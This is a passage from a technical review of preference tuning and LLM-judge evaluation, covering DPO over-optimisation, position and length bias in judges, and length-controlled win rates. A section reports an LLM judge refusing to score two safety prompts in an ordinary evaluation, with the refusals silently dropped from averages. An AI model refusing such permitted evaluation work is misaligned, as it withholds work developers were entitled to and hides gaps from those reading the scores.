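β × ( log[π(chosen) / π(rejected)] + γc ).

In this training objective, γ controls how much influence the reference model has. Setting γ to 1 gives DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the reference model. The experiment compared the best versions of nine models trained with γ from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate again rose and fell together where the reference model had more influence.

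Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margin too hard, far from the reference model, damages writing abilities the model acquired in pre-training. The curves are consistent with that idea but don't prove it. Their measure of distance is also rough, because two equally large changes to a model's weights can affect its answers very differently.

### Training on fresh answers at equal KL divergence

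If quality falls because the stored answers used for training differ from those the model now writes, training on newly written answers should help. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that it does: their online IPO runs had higher win rates than their offline runs on four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Comparing runs at equal KL divergence separates how far a policy has moved from how much it has improved.

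The online runs' advantage was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. If anything, the setup favoured offline training, because Tang and colleagues varied the learning rate, beta and number of steps for the offline runs and pooled the results, but used a single configuration for the online runs. Each win rate covered 2,048 prompts, so the margin of error is about 2 points.

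Still, output quality rose and then fell in both online and offline runs. The online policies trained on labels from a preference model, which became less accurate as the policies' answers grew less like its training data. Labeling fresh answers with a fixed model therefore brings back the weakness that Gao and colleagues had studied in RLHF. Online training did produce a better curve, with a higher peak.

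Tang and colleagues then asked which property of the fresh data was responsible. They saved every pair from an online run and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, but training on them in random order was little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chat dataset. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm. The pairs seem to help most when they come from a policy close to the current one.

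When both answers in each pair were high-quality outputs from fully trained online policies, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model. It improved more when at least one answer came from the SFT model. Offline training starts from that model, so these pairs are on-policy for at least the first steps.

Policies with 3 billion parameters over-optimised too. Their quality generally peaked higher than that of the 770-million-parameter policies, but at a similar KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues had found with RLHF. This seems to conflict with Rafailov and colleagues' finding that larger models degrade less, but the two results may be compatible. Rafailov and colleagues gave every size the same betas, and at the same beta a small model reaches a much higher KL divergence. Size would then affect how quickly a run passes the peak more than the KL divergence at which the peak occurs.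 This explanation is tentative because each size has its own SFT model, and KL divergences from different starting points are not strictly comparable.

### A margin that never stops growing

IPO's loss may explain its milder decline in the Reddit experiments. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) models how the margin changes during training when there are only two possible answers. With clean labels, DPO's margin grows forever, but ever more slowly. Each doubling of the training time eventually adds about 0.69 to the reward margin. IPO's margin approaches its target and stays there.

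Wrong labels change the picture for DPO. If a fraction ε of the labels is the wrong way round, the reward margin settles at

log( (1 − ε) / ε ),

which is 2.9 for 5 per cent of wrong labels and 2.2 for 10 per cent. At that point the policy predicts the labels exactly as often as they are right, and the pushes from correct and incorrect labels cancel. The result holds on average over many labels. Most pairs in a real dataset have a single label, and a large network may be able to fit the wrong ones too.

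Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to SimPO by training as if 5 per cent of the labels were wrong, so that the loss is lowest at a finite margin. Across three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, this version had the highest average score of the compared methods on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. They present this as a sign that a finite target for the margin is usable, and do not claim to have found the best loss.

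Bounding the margin isn't enough to prevent this decline, however, because win rates still rose and then fell when Tang and colleagues used IPO's loss for their main comparison. The basic model also leaves out the unseen answers that cause trouble in practice. It has only two answers, so any probability the rejected answer loses must go to the chosen one. Xu and colleagues report that margins follow the same growth patterns with up to 16 possible answers, but this result doesn't measure the quality of what a model writes.

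### A 2026 run in which both improved

Output quality does not always fall. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters adapted two open models, with 35 and 397 billion parameters, for legal, tax and news work. The company used DPO to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, first for 382 steps on a broad range of tasks and then for 67 steps mainly on research with search tools. In both stages, the loss fell while the accuracy and the margin rose.

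To find out whether the model's own answers had improved, they sampled several answers to each prompt on tasks held out from DPO and scored them with the reward functions from the later reinforcement learning. They report reward@k, the average best score among k sampled answers. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, reward@1 is their mean, 0.5. Reward@2 averages the better score in each of the six possible pairs, which gives 0.67, and reward@4 is 0.8. A model that always gives the same decent answer might do well at k = 1 but would gain nothing from more samples.

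After DPO, reward@k was higher at every k tested in all four groups of tasks: summaries, varied queries, citation quality, and questions about the model's identity. The training metrics and the sampled answers both improved, in a model far larger than those in the 2024 experiments.

Unlike standard DPO, the recipe averaged the implicit reward over an answer's tokens, added a fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer for many of the datasets, and took some rejected answers from the model in training. In the second stage, the developers kept the policy closer to the reference model, lowered the learning rate and made a single pass through the data. They also chose the proportions of the first stage's datasets by training many trial models and evaluating their capabilities. The best mixture for a smaller model performed worse on the target model than one chosen by hand, so findings from small models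 may not carry over.

Chen, Parker and colleagues compare reward@k before and after DPO, so a checkpoint in between could have been better still. Reward@k is also not a head-to-head win rate. In tests after the first stage, scores rose by 9.1 per cent for multilingual tasks and 5.1 per cent for reasoning, relative to the model before DPO, but fell by 2.9 per cent for coding and 3.3 per cent for writing. A model can improve on one kind of task while getting worse on another, and a win rate over mixed prompts would average the two.

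### What the declining runs have in common

| Runs | Parameters | Preference data | Quality of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, low beta | 1 to 6.9 billion | Fixed pairs | Best within about a quarter of an epoch, then falling |
| Rafailov and colleagues, IPO, largest model | 6.9 billion | Fixed pairs | Little or no decline |
| Chen and colleagues, DPO | 2.8 billion | Fixed pairs | Rises, then falls within one epoch |
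| Tang and colleagues, offline IPO | 0.77 and 3 billion | Fixed pairs | Rises, then falls |
| Tang and colleagues, online IPO | 0.77 and 3 billion | New answers, labels from a trained model | Higher peak, then falls |
| *Thomson*, modified DPO | 35 and 397 billion | Mixed, some answers from the model itself | Higher after training than before |

The most consistent difference between runs that maintain their quality and runs that decline is how far the model moves from the reference model. Quality starts to fall at high KL divergence or, in Chen and colleagues' run, after the weights have moved a long way. A low beta, a small model and a long run all make that more likely. IPO kept the distance smaller in the Reddit experiments, and the second stage of *Thomson* included steps to limit it.

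KL divergence alone doesn't determine output quality, because online policies wrote better answers than offline ones at the same divergence. It measures how much the distribution has changed, not whether the probability went to good or bad answers. No single value is safe in every case. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* criticises earlier research for often taking the proxy as given, without asking how far a policy can move given the preference data behind that proxy.

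The evidence is weaker on the other differences. The *Thomson* run combined a larger model, averaged rewards, an added fine-tuning loss and a carefully chosen data mixture. Comparing the model before and after DPO can't show which of these mattered. Model size may have helped too. Most of Rafailov and colleagues' loosely constrained runs with 6.9 billion parameters still got worse with further training, but the 2024 experiments included no model close to 397 billion.

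## What an LLM judge measures when it compares two answers

Rafailov et al. and Chen et al. both used GPT-4 in their 2024 experiments to judge whether a checkpoint's answers had got worse. But an LLM judge's verdict depends partly on its instructions, the order of the two answers and which qualities it weights most heavily.

### One comparison from prompt to score

A comparison starts with a prompt from a fixed set. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used 80 two-part questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding. Arena-Hard, a later test described in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In Arena-Hard, one version of GPT-4 supplies the baseline answers and another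 is the judge.

The judge receives the prompt, the model's answer, the baseline's answer and instructions. Under Zheng and colleagues' instructions, the judge chooses the better answer or declares a tie. Under Arena-Hard's, according to *JudgeBench* (2024), it writes its own answer first and then analyses the other two. Such differences can greatly affect the judge's accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6, and showing it a solution it had written separately reduced it to 3. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems on its own, but the wrong answers in its prompt misled it.

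After the first verdict, the evaluation software swaps the two answers and asks the judge again. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any inconsistent result counts as a tie. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) still counts wins this way. The following example applies the rule to 200 prompts, using invented numbers.

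| Verdict with the new answer first | Verdict with the new answer second | Result | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer | New answer | Win | 80 |
| Baseline | Baseline | Loss | 60 |
| New answer | Baseline | Tie (first position chosen twice) | 45 |
| Baseline | New answer | Tie (second position chosen twice) | 15 |

The win rate is (80 + 60/2) / 200, or 55 per cent. It would have been 62.5 per cent if the developer had always shown the new answer first, and 47.5 per cent if the developer had always shown it second. Choosing the order at random for each prompt takes half as many judgments as asking twice and gives 55 per cent on average, but with more noise.

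A tie under this rule can mean that the answers are equally good or that the judge can't distinguish them. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 60 per cent of prompts, and prefers the new answer on 60 per cent of the rest. The win rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 54 per cent. Swapping the order removes the advantage of coming first, but the resulting ties still pull the win rate towards 50 per cent and can hide a real difference between two checkpoints.

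### What "helpful" means to a judge

Judges usually have to pick the better or more helpful answer. Helpfulness combines correctness, completeness, tone, format and other qualities, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they merge these into a single verdict. When one answer is more complete and the other is clearer, the result depends on how the judge weights completeness and clarity, which the instructions can change.

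Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, estimated the weights for 21 LLM judges. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and asked each judge which answer was better overall. In separate calls, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and empathy. They then fitted

P(judge prefers A) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇),

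where d is +1 if the judge finds more of the attribute in answer A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no clear answer or changes its answer with the order. Each w is the weight of an attribute, and b is a constant.

The weights were stable within each judge but differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. Gemma-3-27B gives more weight to empathy than to correctness, while Gemma-4-31B gives more weight to following instructions than to correctness. On one question about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which answer was better. All 19 rated the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent judgment on insight rated the first more insightful.

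Cao and colleagues conclude that judges mostly see the same qualities in an answer but differ in how they rank those qualities. When two small models with severe position bias were excluded, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons. That figure overstates their agreement because it covers only the comparisons, about 22 per cent of the total, in which both judges gave a clear verdict that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. Agreement was also lower on some of the attributes that matter most, at 66 per cent for the correctness of the final answer and 64 per cent for factual accuracy, so judges sometimes choose different winners because they disagree about which answer is right.

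### Training labels and verdicts from different raters

The people or models who labelled the training pairs may weight qualities such as warmth, completeness and formatting differently from the judge. A model can then learn exactly what the labels reward and still lose the comparison. For example, suppose tuning makes a model's answers warmer than the baseline's, but less complete and less clearly formatted. A judge that gives little weight to warmth may prefer the baseline.

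| | New answer against the baseline | Labellers' weight | Judge's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Equal (0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Completeness | Less (−1) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Warmth | More (+1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Clear format | Less (−1) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum | | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| Chance that the new answer wins | | 60% | 23% |

An LLM judge can disagree with many of the labels in a preference dataset. Cao and colleagues compared their judges' choices with the labels in datasets that included Anthropic's dialogue data, UltraFeedback and summaries of Reddit posts. Agreement ranged from 48 per cent for the smallest judge to 73 per cent for the largest, Kimi K3. When the researchers fitted new weights to each dataset's labels, average agreement rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, so different priorities explain part of the gap. Judges' mistakes and noisy labels probably explain much of the rest.

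Before training, a developer can measure how often the judge agrees with the preference labels by having it label a sample of the stored pairs. If the judge often picks the rejected answer, higher reward accuracy may not bring a higher win rate, even if the policy writes exactly the kind of answer labeled as preferred.

### Agreement with people

In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. When ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers are excluded, GPT-4 agreed with these people 85 per cent of the time on the first question of each pair, and two people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. The exclusions removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With all comparisons included, agreement was 66 per cent between GPT-4 and people and 63 per cent between people. Random guessing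 would give 33 per cent. The results for crowd votes on Chatbot Arena were similar.

When people's choices differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them its verdict. People called the verdict reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34 per cent. Some of the disagreements may have been human mistakes, though a confident explanation can also persuade people.

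Newer judges do hardly any better on the same human labels. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. Agreement was between 79 and 85 per cent when they excluded human ties. They also computed Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

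Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. Chance agreement can't explain all of the gap between these values and the percentages, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If chance agreement is about one third, as they assume, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to 67 per cent agreement, close to GPT-4's 66 per cent with ties included. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from excluding ties from the percentages.

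Judges may not be able to improve much on MT-Bench, given how often people disagree about its answers. On the JudgeBench dataset, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked the correct answer 67 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96 per cent. Judges have become much better at recognising correct answers without agreeing much more often with people about which answer is preferable. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at the other. Norman and colleagues used a single set of instructions and switched off the models' reasoning, so other settings could give different results.

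An LLM judge's agreement with people also depends on how much people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used 1,994 items on which human annotators had an average kappa of 0.80. Of the 54 judges it tested, 27 reached its top tier for agreement with those annotators.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with people's about 70 per cent of the time when the models being compared were closely matched, and nearly 100 per cent of the time when they were far apart in quality. Developers most often need to compare neighbouring checkpoints from one run. These are closely matched, so a judge is least reliable at comparing them.

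### Position bias

Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias with pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65 per cent of the pairs, and Claude-v1 for 24 per cent. The test was hard because the answers were so similar that even people could not always tell them apart.

Newer judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and got inconsistent verdicts in 25 per cent of them from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44 per cent from Qwen3-4B and 76 per cent from Llama3-8B. Norman and colleagues measured how far a judge's choices depart from an even split between the two positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro departed by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2, so Qwen picked one position about 69 per cent of the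 time. Repeating the same comparison doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 judges, but its reliability across repeated runs was 0.99.

A judge's bias on one kind of text is a poor predictor of its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4 points from an even split on MT-Bench. On summaries, though, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs on which Haiku's verdict was biased, and in 794 of them Haiku chose the second summary in both orders. GPT-4o-mini was about 5 points from an even split on MT-Bench, but *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the model gave contradictory verdicts on 78.7 per cent of swapped pairs in one dataset of long texts.

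Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that researchers overstate the importance of these inconsistencies. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a flipped verdict is almost to be expected when two texts are nearly equal in quality, and it does little harm to a ranking. They had six small judges compare school texts and student essays that people had already rated. Gemma-3-4B gave consistent verdicts on only 22 per cent of the school text pairs, while GPT-5.4-nano did so on 78 per cent. Yet the two models' rankings matched the teachers' almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across all judges, consistency on pairs that differed widely in quality predicted an accurate ranking much better than overall consistency did.

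That is reassuring for anyone ranking many texts of very different quality, but less so for preference tuning, because a tuned model's answers are often close in quality to those of the SFT model it started from. Brocai and Becker note that close pairs matter more when the competitors are similarly strong.

### The judge's own answers and related models

Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that LLM judges and people gave six models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 per cent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25 per cent higher. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the data were limited, so Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether judges prefer their own answers.

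*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that research has linked LLM judges' preferences to how familiar a text is to the judge and to which family of models wrote it. If familiarity is the cause, tuning a model on answers from the judge's family could raise its win rate simply by making its writing more familiar to the judge.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* avoids most of the problem by having GPT-5.1 compare two answers that GPT-5.1 wrote under different settings, so any bias toward the judge's own family favors neither answer. It then checks 50 queries with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two checkpoints from one run also come from the same model. If the baseline belongs to the judge's family, as in Arena-Hard, both checkpoints' win rates may be too low, but the comparison between them is still mostly fair.

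### Style and the judge's instructions

A judge's marks can change a lot when a model's style changes but its knowledge barely does. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 3,000 selected conversations. GPT-4's average mark for its answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They attribute the higher marks to a style that GPT-4 prefers, and say that people roughly share this preference. Some of the improvement was surely real, because the original model had not been trained for conversation and often failed to give a usable answer.

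Changing the judge's instructions can also have a large effect. Menezes and colleagues cite a study of 400 harmful requests in which changing the prompt for the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, shifted the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points. They also cite a study in which LLM judges scored refusals on ethical grounds more favourably than people did. A policy that learned to refuse more requests could therefore do better with such a judge and worse with its users.

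Judges may also favour longer answers. Developers who know what a judge rewards can raise a model's score on a judged benchmark without making its answers more useful.

### Why the baseline can change the ranking

Suppose a judge ranks the answers of a later checkpoint, an earlier checkpoint and a baseline on three prompts.

| Prompt | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Later | Earlier | Baseline |
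| 2 | Earlier | Baseline | Later |
| 3 | Baseline | Later | Earlier |

The earlier checkpoint beats the baseline on two of the three prompts, and the later checkpoint beats it on only one. When the two checkpoints are compared directly, the later one wins on two of the three prompts. A developer who looked only at the baseline comparisons would conclude that training had made the model worse. The preferences are non-transitive, because the later checkpoint beats the earlier one, the earlier one beats the baseline, and the baseline beats the later one. This happens even though the judge made no mistake and its ranking on each prompt is consistent.

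LLM judges can also produce such cycles on a single prompt. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found them on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally uses GPT-4-Turbo as the baseline, and attributes them to position bias and weaknesses in the judge's reasoning. The rankings were highly sensitive to the choice of baseline. Brocai and Becker found no strict cycles, and nearly all the inconsistencies involved ties, for example when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Such verdicts can be reasonable if the differences between A and B and between B and C are each too small to notice but add up to a noticeable one. Brocai and Becker also counted a flipped verdict as a tie, which may have removed cycles that position bias would otherwise have caused.

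The baseline matters even if verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For example, one model's answers might all have a reward of 1, while another's have a reward of 3 half the time and −2 the other half.

| Baseline's reward | Steady model's win rate | Uneven model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 54% |
| 3 | 12% | 25% |

A steady model tends to have a higher win rate than a model that is sometimes excellent when the baseline is weak, and a lower one when the baseline is strong. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under the Bradley-Terry model, the policy with the highest possible win rate against one baseline also has the highest possible win rate against every other. But this applies only to the best policy, and checkpoints from earlier in training can rank differently against different baselines.

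### Prompts the judge refuses to score

A judge can also fail to return a verdict. Menezes and colleagues used Claude to mark answers from 1 to 10 on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench with six safety prompts. Claude refused to mark two of the six, whatever the answer said. Its interface returns a refusal as a normal response rather than an error, so the software left out those items without warning and averaged the other four. Menezes and colleagues searched their records and found the same refusals in all eight of the project's earlier reports that used this test.

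Claude refused to mark the same two safety prompts for all six models, so the models' scores were still comparable. But the safety score covered only four of the six prompts, and readers had no way of knowing this. Menezes and colleagues now print the number of marked items next to each score and count the judge's refusals separately.

The result of a pairwise test can depend on how the software counts prompts that the judge refuses to assess. Suppose a judge refuses 20 of 200 prompts and prefers the new model's answer on 108 of the remaining 180. The win rate is 60 per cent if the software drops the refused prompts, 59 per cent if it counts them as ties and 54 per cent if it counts them as losses. Dropping them can distort the comparison, because a judge is most likely to refuse sensitive prompts, where safety tuning should change a model's behaviour most.

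### The best affordable measure, and another proxy

There is a strong case for using LLM judges despite these problems. Judges compare the answers a model writes, which are what users see, but Menezes and colleagues found that reward accuracy can be almost perfect while those answers don't change at all. A judge can also compare hundreds of answers at every checkpoint, which would be slow and expensive with people. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

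But a judge is still a proxy for the people who will use the model, as a reward model is in RLHF. Its errors matter least when they affect both checkpoints equally. If a judge scores a model's answers 5 points too low at every checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints is still right. The comparison goes wrong when training changes a quality that the judge over- or undervalues. In the example of the warmer answers, the labellers would see an improvement while the judge's scores would fall. The win rate could also rise for answers that users like less. When a judge's verdict conflicts with the training metrics, it therefore doesn't settle which checkpoint is better.

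Using several judges may help, but only if they make different mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families followed human ratings better than one large judge did. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in model answers, warns that extra judges don't necessarily provide independent measurements. A majority vote of its eight judges was less accurate than a single judge, Qwen3-8B, trained with DPO on human preferences. Developers can also use human labels to estimate how often a judge errs in each direction, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does with votes from Chatbot Arena. If their budget is limited, a few hundred human labels may be more useful than several extra judges.

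## How answer length affects training metrics and judge verdicts

Preference tuning can greatly change the length of a model's answers, and many judges are biased for or against long answers, so length can distort a comparison between two checkpoints.

### How a policy learns length

Chosen answers are often slightly longer than rejected ones. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2.

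DPO can use this difference because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a small change at every token adds up over a long answer. Suppose an answer has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each token, which gives an average length of 100 tokens. If training halves that chance, the average length doubles to 200 tokens and every token that continues an answer becomes about 0.5 per cent more probable. A chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one then gains about 0.5 in log-probability relative to it. At a beta of 0.1, this adds 0.05 to the reward margin, even though the policy has learned nothing about the content of either answer.

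That is a small gain, and the margin shrinks by the same rule when the chosen answer is shorter. The average gap in the dialogue data is about four tokens, which raises the margin by only 0.002. Despite this weak incentive, when Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on each dataset, the model wrote answers about twice as long, on average, as those in the data. Lower values of beta gave longer answers.

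Labels from a language model can strengthen the effect. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained with DPO on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on labels that favoured the answer from the larger of two models.

Checks on a dataset's preference pairs may not show what the policy has learned about length. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between implicit reward and length on the datasets' answers, but on answers the policy wrote, length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in implicit reward.

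Rafailov and colleagues extended this test in their 2024 study. For each model size and checkpoint, they fitted

log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = γ × (length of y) + error

to the model's own answers to held-out prompts, with γ as the fitted slope, and recorded how much of the variation length explained. It explained far more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. It also explained more in runs that stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity, or little room to move, relies on simple features such as length. (Loosely constrained runs still write the longest answers. Length just accounts for less of what has changed in them.)

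Part of this correlation comes from how the implicit reward is calculated. When a policy writes its own answer, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward even if training taught the policy nothing about length. The expected log-ratio can be negative for stored answers, so some of the contrast that Park and colleagues found would appear in any tuned model. The doubling of answer length is better evidence that DPO exploits length.

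### A penalty on length

Park and colleagues added a length term to the DPO loss:

−log σ( reward margin + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected) ).

With α at 0.01 and a chosen answer 20 tokens longer than the rejected one, the loss starts as if the margin were already 0.2, and the pair's weight in the gradient drops from 0.50 to 0.45. If the chosen answer is 20 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.55. Pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter therefore have more influence on training.

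The penalty made answers considerably shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate. GPT-4 judged the answers against the datasets' chosen answers. The benefit was clearer when runs with answers of about the same length were compared. Penalised runs with a low beta had higher win rates than ordinary runs with a beta of 0.5, by close to 20 per cent on dialogue and 15 per cent on summaries.

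Park and colleagues also used the penalty to study why DPO peaks early. In an ordinary run on the dialogue data, answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. The penalised run improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than the ordinary run, answers about half as long and less than 40 per cent of the KL divergence. They suspect that the model in the ordinary run quickly learned to write long answers, which raised its win rate, and then failed to learn subtler qualities.

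That can't fully explain why win rates rise and then fall. When Rafailov and colleagues applied the same penalty to a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, the win rate still fell at high KL divergence, and they thought the penalty might have made the decline worse. Their penalised model did better once they corrected for length, but it lost to the ordinary one when both stayed close to the reference model.

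### Whether current judges favour longer answers

Recent results conflict, partly because researchers measure the preference for longer answers in different ways. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human annotators on 2,205 pairs in seven languages. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 60.2 per cent for the annotators. Ten of the 12 judges favoured longer answers more than the annotators did.

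When assessing overall quality, judges chose the longer answer about as often as people did if the lengths differed by less than 25 per cent, but 9.1 percentage points more often than people did if one answer was at least twice as long. Answers from Park and colleagues' DPO and SFT models differed in length by roughly a factor of two. Longer answers also differed in content, so length alone may not explain the 9.1-point difference.

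In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) expanded answers in 50 pairs to about 2.8 times their length while keeping the content roughly constant, so an unbiased judge should declare a tie. His score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Norman and colleagues tested the same five judges on ordinary MT-Bench pairs and calculated the correlation between length difference and verdict.

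| Judge | Soumik, padded answers | Norman and colleagues, ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

The two columns use different scales, but three of these judges clearly favour padding in one test and show no preference for length in the other. The correlations are surprisingly low because Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators preferred longer answers. If people do so on MT-Bench too, a judge that usually agrees with them should show some correlation with length. Norman and colleagues limit their finding to the one set of instructions they used. Soumik's two negative scores come from 50 pairs and could be due to chance.

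Reward models can also favour short answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), four of five reward models picked the correct solution to a mathematics problem more often when it was the concise one. One of them was 84.9 per cent accurate when the correct answer was concise and 71.0 per cent accurate when it was verbose. An older model showed the opposite pattern, with 49.5 per cent accuracy for concise correct answers and 83.7 per cent for verbose ones.

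Developers therefore have to test their own judge with their own instructions. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) point out that padding may look thorough or long-winded, so their test pads the better answer as well as the worse one. If the test padded only the worse answers, a judge biased against padding would pass it.

### Which way length moves the win rate

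If a judge favours length and training makes answers longer, the raw win rate goes up, which can hide a decline in the answers' content. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) shows how strong this effect can be. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3 per cent when it was asked to answer in as much detail as possible and 22.9 per cent when it was asked to be concise.

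A falling raw win rate is harder to attribute to a judge biased toward longer answers. If the model's answers have become longer, that bias would have raised its win rate, so something else must have outweighed it.

Truncation is one possible cause of a lower win rate. Evaluation software limits the number of tokens per answer, and a model that writes longer answers reaches that limit more often. Soumik's five judges each preferred a complete answer to a truncated one in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. Suppose the limit cuts off 5 per cent of an earlier checkpoint's answers and 25 per cent of a later one's, truncated answers always lose, and complete answers win 55 per cent of the time for both. The win rate drops from 52 to 41 per cent even though the model's complete answers are as good as before, and a higher limit would remove the drop.

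Repetition also makes answers longer and worse. A model that repeats a phrase until it reaches the length limit raises the average length, but few judges would reward the result. The fault is in the model, so raising the limit only produces more repetition.

The judge may also favor concise answers, either by default or because it was instructed to. In that case, longer answers lower the win rate directly, and users who like detail might disagree with the verdicts.

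Finally, the policy may have started giving shorter answers, perhaps because of a length penalty or a dataset full of short refusals. A judge that prefers longer answers then lowers its win rate even if the short answers are correct and sufficient, as with GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers.

### Length-controlled win rates

The AlpacaEval benchmark compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

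P(model wins) = σ( model term + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + instruction term ).

The model term captures how good the model is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term captures how hard each instruction is. The length difference is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the fitted weight on length. Tanh flattens out, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one.

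The length-controlled win rate is the average of the regression's predictions over all the instructions, with the length term set to zero and the other two terms kept as fitted. For example, if φ is 0.5, the answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the other terms are zero, the regression predicts a win rate of 59 per cent with the length term and 50 per cent without it. The length-controlled rate is a prediction because the judge is never given answers of equal length.

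With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9 per cent with concise answers to 51.6 per cent with detailed ones. The correction lowered the win rate of one DPO-tuned Mistral model from 34.9 to 30.0 per cent and raised that of a 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long, from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent.

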